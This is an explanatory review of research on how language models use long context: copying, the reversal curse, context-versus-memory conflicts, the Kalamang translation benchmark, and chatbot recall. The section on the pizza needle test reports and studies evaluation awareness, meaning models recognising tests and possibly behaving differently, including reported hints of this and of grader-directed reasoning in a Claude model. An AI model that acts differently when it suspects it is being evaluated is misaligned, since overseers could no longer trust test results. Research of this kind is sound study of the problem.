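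Both groups found that it helps if a model writes down the evidence before answering. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant text, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. This raised its already high score on RULER by up to 4 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues required models to cite the lines that supported their answers. This raised the scores of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points on questions from NoLiMa in texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but it did not help GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

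### What written reasoning adds and costs

Written reasoning helped models only modestly on CL-bench, though it ought to give them a similar advantage. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2 per cent of the tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 23.7 per cent at its highest. Kimi K2 gained the most, at 5.7 percentage points. In several areas, GPT-5.2 gained nothing or did slightly worse. The benefit tended to be larger for long contexts, where the model has more to sort through.

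Reasoning can also make it harder for a model to go back to the text. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long list of keys and their values, and asked for the value of one key. The prompt named the key in half of the experiment, and in the other half the model had to solve a mathematical problem to find out which key to look up. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters usually solved the problem, but were then substantially worse at giving the right value than when the prompt named the key. This happened at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Whitecross and Rahimi call the effect "lost in thought".

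Whitecross and Rahimi also tested whether the models had forgotten what to look for. Partway through the model's answer, they inserted the correct key and the exact text that came before the value in the list. The model then only had to copy the value, but it still often made one up. They suggest that the model's written reasoning contains many related words and numbers, which interfere with copying from the original list.

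This failure is surprising because induction heads do this kind of copying. The models worked out which key they needed, which was the difficult part, but then failed at the mechanical step of copying. A wrong answer about a document therefore does not always mean that the model misunderstood it.

To fix the problem, Whitecross and Rahimi trained two of the models to mark their quotations from the text. The model chooses what to quote and when, but within a quotation, software restricts it to words that continue an exact match, so it cannot misquote. For example, if the model has written "Only the brass" inside a quotation from the brass-key story, it can only write "key" or end the quotation.

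The version based on Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.0 to 97.6 per cent on tasks that required a calculation before the look-up in short texts, and from 7.5 to 86.3 per cent in long ones. These figures overstate the method's benefit, since the training included tasks of the same kind. But the models also improved on two independent collections of long-context tests. On one, both models gained more than 16 points on average, and the version based on Llama rose from 21.3 to 53.2 on a task of ranking passages by relevance. The training texts had at most 10,000 tokens, but the gains extended to texts of 128,000. The experiments don't cover frontier models, which may have less of this problem.

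Extra reasoning seems to help very little when a conclusion requires an exact count. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), asked more than a hundred model variants to count the items in a list such as "a, a, a, a", and lengthened the list until each model failed. All the models lost count far below the limits of their context windows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted perfectly up to a certain length and then gave round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Reasoning variants often used several times as many tokens as the plain versions, but they could count only slightly further, and some did worse.

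For several models, changing the repeated character or the separator changed how far they could count. The number of items does not depend on which letter is repeated, so a model that used only the content should not have been affected. Dai and Fan found a related effect inside Gemma 3, where changing the character changed which internal features carried the count. They conclude that the model has no single counter for every kind of list.

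### Is copying a fault or a form of note-taking?

Much of what reasoning models write when they work on a long text is copied from that text. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured how much. They went through the reasoning with a sliding window of *n* tokens and checked whether each sequence occurred anywhere in the prompt. The overlap rate is

(sequences that also occur in the prompt) ÷ (all sequences in the reasoning)

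Seven reasoning models were tested on arithmetic problems of 10 to 20 steps, with the necessary numbers scattered through a long text full of other numbers. For sequences of three tokens, the overlap in Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 20.0 per cent at 8,000 tokens to 29.7 per cent at 64,000, the lowest of the seven. In Qwen-3.5-Plus, it rose from 41.5 to 70.8 per cent.

Part of this rise may be chance, since a longer prompt contains more short sequences that the model could reproduce by accident. Chance matches are unlikely for sequences of ten tokens, yet when the prompt had 64,000 tokens, more than half of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning came from the prompt.

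Fang and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3.2's ten-token overlap was below 40 per cent, it answered 55 to 64 per cent of the problems correctly and wrote about 21,000 tokens of reasoning. Above that level, its accuracy fell to 11 per cent and eventually to zero, while its reasoning grew to more than 58,000 tokens. The pattern was the same when the researchers compared problems with equal numbers of steps, to check whether harder problems were causing both more copying and more mistakes.

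That still doesn't show that copying causes the mistakes. A model may copy more and more of the text because it is already failing to find the numbers it needs.

It matters more which parts of the text a model copies. A program had generated the problems, so Fang and colleagues knew exactly which sentences were necessary. They divided the overlap with those sentences by the overlap with the rest of the prompt, and this ratio was clearly higher for correct answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly, it had copied more of the necessary sentences and less of everything else, and five of the other six models showed the same pattern. Fang and colleagues conclude that copying is not harmful in itself.

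They also trained three Qwen models by rewarding them for copying the necessary sentences and penalizing them for copying others. On five benchmarks, these models scored up to 4.6 points higher on average than models rewarded only for correct answers, and they copied less and reasoned more briefly. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but the new reward also gives the model information about which sentences matter, so the improvement may come from better selection rather than less copying.

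Selective copying resembles ordinary note-taking. A lawyer answering a question about a long contract will often write out the two or three clauses that decide it. A model has an additional reason to do this, because whatever it writes becomes part of its context and is then close to the answer. The experiments in which models recited or cited their evidence first suggest that this can help. If the brass-key story were part of a novel, a model answering the question about Wednesday would do well to copy out the two handovers and the sentence about the cellar, but not every page that mentions a door, which would only make the text longer.

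How much a model quotes in its reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how well it has used the text. A reader can judge this better by checking whether the model quoted the sentences its conclusion depends on, and whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In a chat, the model often receives the material in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, and split each into several parts, or "shards". The first message gives only the general aim, such as finding out how long something will take, and each later message adds one more piece of information. By the end, the context window holds everything in the original instruction, but spread over several turns and mixed with the model's own replies.

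As the title indicates, models lose their way in such conversations, plausibly because they answer too early. Suppose a model has read the brass-key story, and when a user asks who could open the cellar, it replies "Ines". The user then mentions that the question is about Monday evening, when Tomas had the key. The correct answer has changed, but the model's earlier reply is still in the window, and the next reply may build on it. The model has to revise its earlier conclusion as well as take in the new fact. If the first message had mentioned Monday, the model would not have had an earlier conclusion to revise.

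The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be better at this. About half of the tasks in CL-bench are presented over several turns, and later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. But Dou and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't cover long dialogues in which a model has to correct misconceptions and take account of feedback.

A second benchmark from Tencent and Fudan, *CL-bench Life* (2026), comes closer to everyday conversation. Its 405 tasks use material such as disorderly group chats and fragmentary records of people's activities. The best of ten frontier models solved 19.3 per cent of them, and the average was 13.8 per cent. These scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the fragmentation. To measure that, the researchers would also have to give the models the same facts in a single, orderly document.

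## Does a model use text in its window differently from what it learned in training?

Researchers have found that models often draw conclusions from a text in the window that they fail to draw after training on the same text. Even the best models often misuse the new material in CL-bench, but this doesn't show that they use text in the window more shallowly than what they learned in training, because CL-bench doesn't include models trained on the same material.

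### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often couldn't do this with facts from their training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order.

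In a separate experiment, the researchers skipped the training and put one such sentence in the prompt, after three worked examples. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model, as percentages of correct answers:

| Order of the sentence | Learned in training, question in the same order | Learned in training, question reversed | In the window, question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
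| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name when prompted with the description. The failure also occurred in smaller GPT-3 models and in Llama, and it persisted when the training set included other facts in both orders.

Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored at least 96 per cent when the text was in its window, which suggests that the task was easy. The sentence just before the question contained only one name, so a model could answer "who" by copying that name without connecting it to the description.

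Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation of the reversal curse. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" adjusts the weights so that the name makes the description more probable, but doesn't necessarily make the description lead to the name. When the sentence is in the window, the question comes after it, so attention can reach both the name and the description.

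Facts about real people showed a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given those parents, could name the famous child only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but didn't name him when asked who her son was. This evidence is less certain because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

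Later work showed that the reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80 per cent right on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became far better at reversed facts.

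### The same facts in both places

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison harder by putting a whole set of training documents in the window at once, though for the largest sets they included only an eighth of the documents. They either gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the documents in its window or fine-tuned it on them, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the right answer and to several wrong ones.

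The first experiment used the invented celebrities from the 2023 study. The wrong answer choices were other celebrities' names, so the model could no longer answer by copying the only name in the text. It got nearly all the reversed questions right when the text was in its window, but almost none after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose a name that had come at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the description was.

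The researchers also wrote facts with nonsense words, so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. One text says that "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model has to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another says that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. The model has to pick the valid conclusion, that all troff are yomp, from six statements about troff and yomp. A larger set of documents describes 110 categories of animals and objects that are related in the same way as real ones, but with nonsense words for everything.

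On all of these sets, the model did better with the text in its window than after plain fine-tuning. The advantage was large for the syllogisms, smaller for the reversed comparisons, and close to zero for questions about categories when the documents gave only one fact about them. After fine-tuning, the model also got some reversals right in the larger set, perhaps because it could infer the same answer from other facts. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds through the wings.

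Fine-tuning often worked better than putting the documents in the window when the researchers added to the training data. They had a model read the documents and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then included these in the training set. A fine-tuned model can therefore reach the same conclusions if its training data states them, but a model first had to work them out from text in its window.

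Model size also mattered. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, plain fine-tuning worked better than putting the text in the window on some tests, including syllogisms. In a test of an invented mathematical procedure, putting examples in the window generally worked better when there were few of them. With more examples, the results from fine-tuning improved, while those from the window stayed about the same.

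When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words but kept the relations in the text the same, the model did much worse with that text in its window.

The study used only one family of models, which is now several generations old. Fine-tuning is also a poor substitute for a model's original training, in which a well-known fact may appear thousands of times in many different sentences. The results therefore show that models can use text in the window more flexibly than facts learned through brief fine-tuning, but not that this holds for everything learned in training.

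### Facts that a model has stored but cannot produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google and the Technion tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from the models' training. The facts came from Wikipedia, and one was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers asked each question eight times and counted it as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were correct.

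Calderon and colleagues called a fact encoded, or stored in the weights, if a model could supply it after reading the article up to the point where the fact appears, either by completing the article's sentence or by answering a question that replaced the sentence. They called a fact known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed.

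Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model passed all four tests.

Models still found reversed questions harder, though much less so than in 2023. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent when the question was direct and 74 per cent when it was reversed. But when the researchers offered four possible answers, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones. The models had apparently stored a link that worked in both directions, but sometimes needed to see the answer to use that link.

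Rare facts were also hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, almost as many as from the most visited fifth (99.5 per cent). But it could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Rewording the questions made no significant difference, so the models didn't depend on the exact phrasing of the articles.

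Written reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded. GPT-5 gained more on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find the stored fact, because these questions need little inference. The window probably helps too, because it holds the model's written reasoning.

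The facts all came from Wikipedia, and each question took only one step to answer, so the results may not hold for other kinds of knowledge. Still, a fact that a model has evidently stored in its weights can be harder for it to use than one in its context window.

### When a passage contradicts training

If a text says that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and a model answers "Warsaw", the answer could have come from the text or from the weights. If the text says "London" instead, the two sources give different answers, so the model's reply shows which one it relied on. A model shouldn't always follow the text. It should accept that a new team has won the World Cup, for example, but not a falsehood that someone has planted in a web page.

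Researchers have disagreed about whether models usually follow the text in the window or what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences between the experiments. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues put wrong answers into passages and found that seven models ignored the passage about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models followed a contradicting document when it was the only one, but tended not to follow it when it came after evidence for what they had learned in training.

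*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on short prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. Some smaller models seemed to follow the text only because they had memorised no competing answer. The smaller Pythia models, for instance, could not name the author of any book in the test even when the prompt contained no false statement.

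The models' answers also depended on the text around the false statement. When the researchers replaced the statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim, the probability of the claim's answer rose in every model, typically by 19 percentage points. This could mean that the models used the content, since a fuller account gives a reader more reason to believe a claim. But irrelevant text sometimes had a similar effect. In Pythia-2.8B, a passage about plant cells between the claim and the question raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 29 to 93 per cent. The same kind of filler made many Qwen3 and Ministral models return to the memorised answer instead.

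The form of the question mattered even more. Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers changed by 95 percentage points between the plain question and a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of Poland is", although the paper's abstract gives the largest such effect as 80 points. The change may not be entirely a failure to read the text, because a person might take "Of course" as a hint that the previous sentence was wrong. But a result from a single prompt shows little about how a model handles such conflicts in general.

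*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the window is least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are disputed. It also finds that whether a fact is of this kind predicts whether the answer changes better than how well known the fact is. This is unfortunate, because models most need to rely on newer text for facts that change.

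The answer "London" shows that the model relied on the passage, but is weak evidence that the model used the passage's content. The question repeats the words "the capital of Poland", so the model could have copied the answer. Ruling this out requires a passage that implies an answer without stating it.

### Documents about invented people and places

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote such questions about the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, including the Apollo programme. They made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing the people, places, numbers and dates. They kept the order of events and made sure the sums still added up. The same reasoning leads to the right answer in every version, but only the original matches what the models learned in training.

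All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when they had to reason and the answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, for a small OLMo model on questions that required inference but no arithmetic or dates. Models therefore seem to reason more easily from a text when its material is familiar.

The models may have scored lower on the fictitious questions because unfamiliar names are harder to process, as the results with nonsense names also suggest. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on the reasoning questions and just as much on questions whose answer the document states outright, so its difficulty can't lie only in the reasoning. The lower scores could also mean that the models had been recalling stored answers instead of reasoning, but when they got a fictitious question wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the real article.

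### Reasoning against a familiar order

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, studied conclusions that require combining several statements. For example, if Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, then Leo is taller than Zoe, although no statement compares the two.

Russin and colleagues describe two strategies for making such comparisons. Most people can tell that a windmill is larger than a toaster without intermediate steps, because they already have a rough idea of the size of each. This is the geometric strategy. In the algebraic strategy, the reasoner goes through the given statements one by one.

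The strategies should lead to different mistakes. A model that has learned where each item belongs on a scale should be more accurate when the items are far apart, whereas a model that works through a chain of statements should be less accurate, because distant items take more steps to compare. In 15 of 18 language models, accuracy rose with distance for familiar comparisons, such as countries by population, and fell with distance for arbitrary heights stated in the window. A group of 40 people showed the same pattern.

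The researchers then tested the two strategies against each other. They gave the models statements about familiar things, such as the populations of US states, that matched the real order, reversed it or shuffled it. The correct answer was always the one that followed from the statements. They did this for 110 combinations of model and topic.

When the models answered without written reasoning, they were more accurate with statements that agreed with the real order than with statements that reversed it in 81 of the 110 combinations. The models that knew the real order best tended to do worst when it was reversed. A larger reasoning budget, up to 1,024 tokens, raised accuracy on the reversed statements in 98 combinations. This shows that answers without written reasoning often understate what a model can do with a text, though the models did not necessarily recover fully in all 98.

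A model could in principle handle the reversed statements by recalling the real order and giving the opposite answer, but this wouldn't work with the shuffled ones. Qwen3-32B used more reasoning for items that were further apart in both conditions, as it should if it was following the chain of statements.

Prior knowledge interfered with people's answers too. Of 99 people who compared the weights of animals, those who read shuffled statements were less accurate than those whose statements matched reality. So when a model's training interferes with its reading, we can't conclude that it doesn't understand the text unless we would conclude the same about people.

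Russin and colleagues also erased the information about an item's rank from Qwen3-32B's internal representations. The model got worse at familiar comparisons, but its accuracy after written reasoning didn't suffer. When they disabled 32 attention heads that attend to the relevant statements during reasoning, the opposite happened. Trained knowledge and text in the window therefore seem to affect the answer through largely separate mechanisms, at least in this task and model.

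### Consequences for the two explanations

Surface pattern completion can't easily explain correct answers about the shuffled statements, because no single sentence contains the answer and the order stored in the weights gives the wrong answer to half of such questions on average. A model that still answers them correctly after written reasoning must be using what the statements say. A correct reversal in the window is weaker evidence, because the model could find the description by its wording and pick the nearest name.

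The idea that a model uses what a text says also doesn't explain why it would reason worse about people with unfamiliar names, or why irrelevant prose about plant cells would change its answer about a capital city.

A model's use of a fact stored in its weights also depends on form, since it may fail when a question reverses the order in which it learned the fact. This removes one argument for the surface explanation, that text in the window is "only text" while a model's real knowledge is in its weights. If a contract has a notice period of 11 days where most have 30, the model's training may interfere with its reading, so a user has good reason to check that clause.

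## What do impressive examples of recall show about how capable a system is?

A striking example of recall shows that a system can find and reuse text, but usually not how it does so. Two examples from 2024 became well known. A Claude model found a planted sentence about pizza and remarked that it might be part of a test, and a Gemini model used a grammar book to translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Later research has given simpler explanations for much of what happened in both cases, though not all of it.

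### The pizza sentence

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a version of the needle test in which the testers picked one of 30 needles at random for each prompt and hid it either in Paul Graham's essays or in a mixture of Wikipedia, legal, financial and medical documents. Opus found the needle 99.4 per cent of the time on average, and 98.3 per cent at 200,000 tokens.

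When asked about pizza toppings, Opus quoted the needle, which named figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the most delicious combination. It then wrote that the sentence seemed out of place among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. It also wrote that it suspected someone had inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention", and that the documents contained nothing else about pizza toppings.

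Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, posted the response on X, and VentureBeat reprinted his post. He wrote that Opus had recognised an artificial test "constructed by us to test its attention abilities" and praised its "meta-awareness". The story combines a retrieved sentence, a judgement that the sentence didn't belong, and a claim about self-awareness, and the evidence for each is different.

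The retrieval is easy to explain. The question and the needle were both about pizza toppings. The testers had also started the response with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:", so the model only had to continue with a quotation. Attention heads that copy text can do this regardless of what the sentence means.

The judgement is more interesting, because Opus could not have copied it from an essay about startups. Part of it may have been easy, though, because a model trained to predict text will give "goat cheese" a low probability in the middle of an essay about programming. Describing the other documents correctly is harder, since the description has to draw on many passages. But it covers only their topics, and a model could give it without following what any of the essays argues.

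An earlier Claude model was already sensitive to sentences that didn't belong. In December 2023, Anthropic tried to explain in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* why that model did badly on the needle about Dolores Park, often replying that the essays gave no definitive answer. When Anthropic planted a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" in the text of a spending bill, the model detected the sentence but tended not to call the day a real holiday. When asked about a sentence that Graham had actually written, about what he did a few hours before Yahoo's purchase of his company became public, the model answered correctly wherever the sentence appeared.

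Anthropic suspected that the model was reluctant because it had been trained not to make claims that a document doesn't support. Starting the model's response with a phrase about "the most relevant sentence" raised its score from 27 to 98 per cent. So Claude 2.1's apparently poor memory was probably related to the apparent self-awareness of Claude 3 Opus a few months later.

### Did the model recognise a test?

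Albert's account goes further than Opus's response. Opus suggested that the pizza advice might be a joke or a test, and it did not say who might be testing it. The question was also a strong clue, since few people would search a collection of essays about startups for advice on pizza.

VentureBeat suggested that Opus could have learned about needle tests from its training data. That would explain where it got the idea of a test, but it would still have had to apply the idea to these documents. People also recognise trick questions because they have seen others. The suggestion does weaken the claim about self-awareness, because a system can classify a situation as a test without being aware of itself. A simple program that flags sentences with unusual vocabulary could print a warning that someone may have planted them.

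The model card is more restrained than Albert's post. It reports that Anthropic noticed such remarks "in certain instances" while examining samples, and concludes that the artificial nature of the task could become a limitation. It doesn't give the frequency of the remarks.

Researchers now study this behaviour as evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use and perhaps to act differently. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites the pizza remark as a real-world example. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer of each model, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

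But a probe may succeed by detecting what tests usually look like. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B. Standard probes learn from benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in layout as well as in purpose. Devbunova therefore had another model rewrite ordinary chat messages in the format of a benchmark, for instance as multiple-choice questions, and also collected conversational prompts from a test dataset. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as a test:

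| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test in benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test in conversational format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary use in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Ordinary use in conversational format | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The standard probe's output depended almost entirely on format. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on the output, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formal language.

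The second column seems to show that the model also has information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this result as a genuine signal. However, the conversational tests all came from one dataset, and the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although they were also tests. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the standard method than evidence that this model is really aware of tests.

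Evaluation awareness in newer models goes beyond a signal that a probe can read. In 2026, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of it in Claude Opus 4.8, along with a tendency to reason about how someone would grade the model's output, but judged that the effects on its behaviour were only modest. Remarks about being tested now merit serious attention, but researchers are still studying how far they depend on the surface features of tests.

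### Learning Kalamang from a book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) used it for a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, which tests whether a model can translate between Kalamang and English using reference material in its context window. According to *Cartridges* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, this material consists of a grammar book, a bilingual word list, and 375 pairs of sentences.

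In February 2024, Google's *Our next-generation model* claimed that Gemini 1.5 Pro, when given a grammar manual, learned to translate from English to Kalamang about as well as a person learning from the same content. If the model did this by reading the rules of the language and applying them, as a student would, that would be very good evidence that it used what the manual said, because it could hardly have known Kalamang beforehand.

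Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested this idea by splitting the book into two parts. One part contained its example sentences and word pairs with their English translations, which made up less than a fifth of the text. The other contained the grammatical explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one in Google's claim, and scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their words and character sequences matched a correct translation.

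| Material in the window | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English, and nearly as well for translating into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of words in the test sentences that also appeared in the prompt. The explanations probably helped because they mention Kalamang words in passing, since the researchers found no significant benefit from them beyond this extra vocabulary.

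They also trained a small translation model on the book's sentence pairs, which takes about an hour on a single graphics processor. It scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, though it was nearly 6 points worse in the other direction. A system can therefore reach 34.2 without doing anything like studying a grammar.

The comparison with a person has problems too. Aycock and colleagues point out that the original test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each, and that the person could have learned from the examples while taking the test. In Google's evaluation, the same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, also rated both their own translations and the models'.

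Gemini could perhaps use some grammar when it came attached to an example, which complicates the conclusion that grammar doesn't help. Linguists often gloss an example by adding a line that labels the parts of each word. In the Kalamang sentence for "The dog ate the fish", the gloss labels an ending on the word for "fish" as an object marker. Gemini scored 26.6 for translation into Kalamang with plain sentence pairs and 33.7 with glossed ones. Glosses made no real difference for translation into English. They state grammatical facts, but they also separate words into their parts, which may help with vocabulary.

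Aycock and colleagues looked for such an effect in tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In one, the model had to pick a real Kalamang sentence over a version with the words in a different order. In another, it had to write the gloss. On both, the model did best when given the examples and a list of standardised grammatical features, such as word order, that was almost as long as the book's explanations. But it did only slightly better than with the examples alone. For glosses, it got 46.1 per cent of word parts correct, compared with 45.4 per cent with the examples alone and 44.0 per cent for a baseline that relied on how frequent each label was.

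The study corrects an account of how the model learned, but doesn't show that it learned nothing. The model can't translate a new Kalamang sentence by repeating a passage, because the sentence isn't in the book. It has to find examples with the right words, work out which part of each translation matches which word, and put the parts together in a new sentence. Aycock and colleagues caution that their results don't mean language models can't understand books in general. The grammar was also written for linguists, and many human readers would turn to the examples first.

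### What later models do with Kalamang

Later studies of other languages have reached different conclusions about how much grammar descriptions help models. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. One study, on Manchu, found dictionaries more useful than grammar, as Aycock and colleagues would expect. Another found that models could learn something about constructed languages from descriptions of their grammar, but had trouble generalising to complex constructions.

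Šnajdr and colleagues then tried to train the skill itself. They gave two small models translation problems in languages other than Kalamang. Each prompt included dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. The models received a higher reward when their translation was closer to the correct one.

Training with rewards raised Qwen3-4B's score for translating English to Kalamang from 0.26 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary training, in which the model imitated correct translations in the same training languages, worked better for those languages but much worse for unfamiliar ones. Across Kalamang and four other languages, the average score was 0.18 before training, 0.09 after imitation and 0.27 after training with rewards.

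This training included no Kalamang, so the model must have improved at using the prompt, or at something simpler such as giving its answer in the required form. The prompts combined all three kinds of material, so the gain doesn't show whether the model learned to apply grammatical rules or to make better use of examples. Aycock and colleagues used a different measure, so their scores can't be compared with these.

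There seem to be no published Kalamang scores for the frontier models of 2026. High scores would now be harder to interpret, because the grammar book has been public since 2022 and a newer model may have learned some Kalamang from it in training. Researchers would also have to test how well the model does without the book.

### How people judge a chatbot that refers back

Readers of the two stories above judged a system's abilities from what it recalled, and people do something similar on a smaller scale in ordinary conversations. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) measured how much a reference to an earlier remark affects people's impressions.

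In their experiment, 169 people talked to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing their teeth. Most were young, with an average age of 22.7, and all had responded to university advertisements. The researchers assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One quoted what the person had said the week before, another paraphrased it, and the third mentioned the previous conversation only in general terms.

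After the last session, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. They found it more intelligent when it paraphrased them (*p* = 0.009) or quoted them (*p* = 0.03) than when it did neither. They also found both versions more engaged in the discussion, but only the paraphrasing version significantly more competent. Neither version made them more eager to keep using the chatbot. The researchers made many comparisons, so the weaker results could be due to chance.

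The three versions of the chatbot were almost equally capable. All followed the same script and used the same software to sort participants' replies into categories. The chatbot quoted a reply by pasting it into a sentence, and paraphrased one by looking up a sentence that the researchers had written in advance for that category. For example, a week after a participant gave a reply about avoiding gum disease, it used the words "flossing helps prevent gum disease". The version that recalled most naturally was therefore using paraphrases that the researchers had written.

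In interviews with 15 of the participants, one person whose replies the chatbot had quoted said they had not expected it "to be that smart" and found it a little unnerving. Another recognized the method and complained that it was "just copying and pasting". After learning about all three versions, ten of the 15 preferred paraphrases, five preferred quotations, and none preferred the general version. One person who had used the general version said that the chatbot referred to its own question and not to the answer, so the answer didn't seem to matter.

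People who use today's chatbots may react differently. Some participants were surprised because they expected so little, and their surprise wore off. Flossing is also a narrow subject. But the study shows that people can credit a system with more intelligence because it refers to something they said earlier, which a very simple program can do. It doesn't show whether they would distinguish a chatbot that only mentions an earlier remark from one that changes its advice because of it.

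### From recall to sophistication

People who are impressed when a system recalls a detail from a long text reason roughly that it must have understood what it read, because a person who recalled that detail would have read the text closely and understood it.

When a person shows impressive recall, it is sensible to infer that they are capable. Anthropic compares 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages. Someone who could quote a single odd sentence from 500 pages after one reading, without looking back, would need extraordinary concentration. A model, however, has the text in its input when it answers. A word processor's search function can also find the sentence, and people don't take that as a sign of careful reading.

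The comparison with people can also mislead in the other direction. A person with both versions of a poem on the desk can easily list the missing lines, but the models in AbsenceBench often failed to do so. We can infer little about how difficult a task is for a model from how difficult it is for people, whether the model succeeds or fails.

Selection is a separate problem. People share the transcripts that surprise them, and they may have looked through many others first. If a model makes a remark of a certain kind in a proportion *r* of its responses, the chance that at least one of *N* independent responses contains such a remark is

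1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

Anthropic generated 20 prompts for every combination of text length and needle position. Ten lengths and ten positions, for example, would give 2,000 responses. Even if Opus commented on the test in only one response in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one such comment would be 86 per cent. The published response therefore doesn't show whether the behaviour was typical or very rare.

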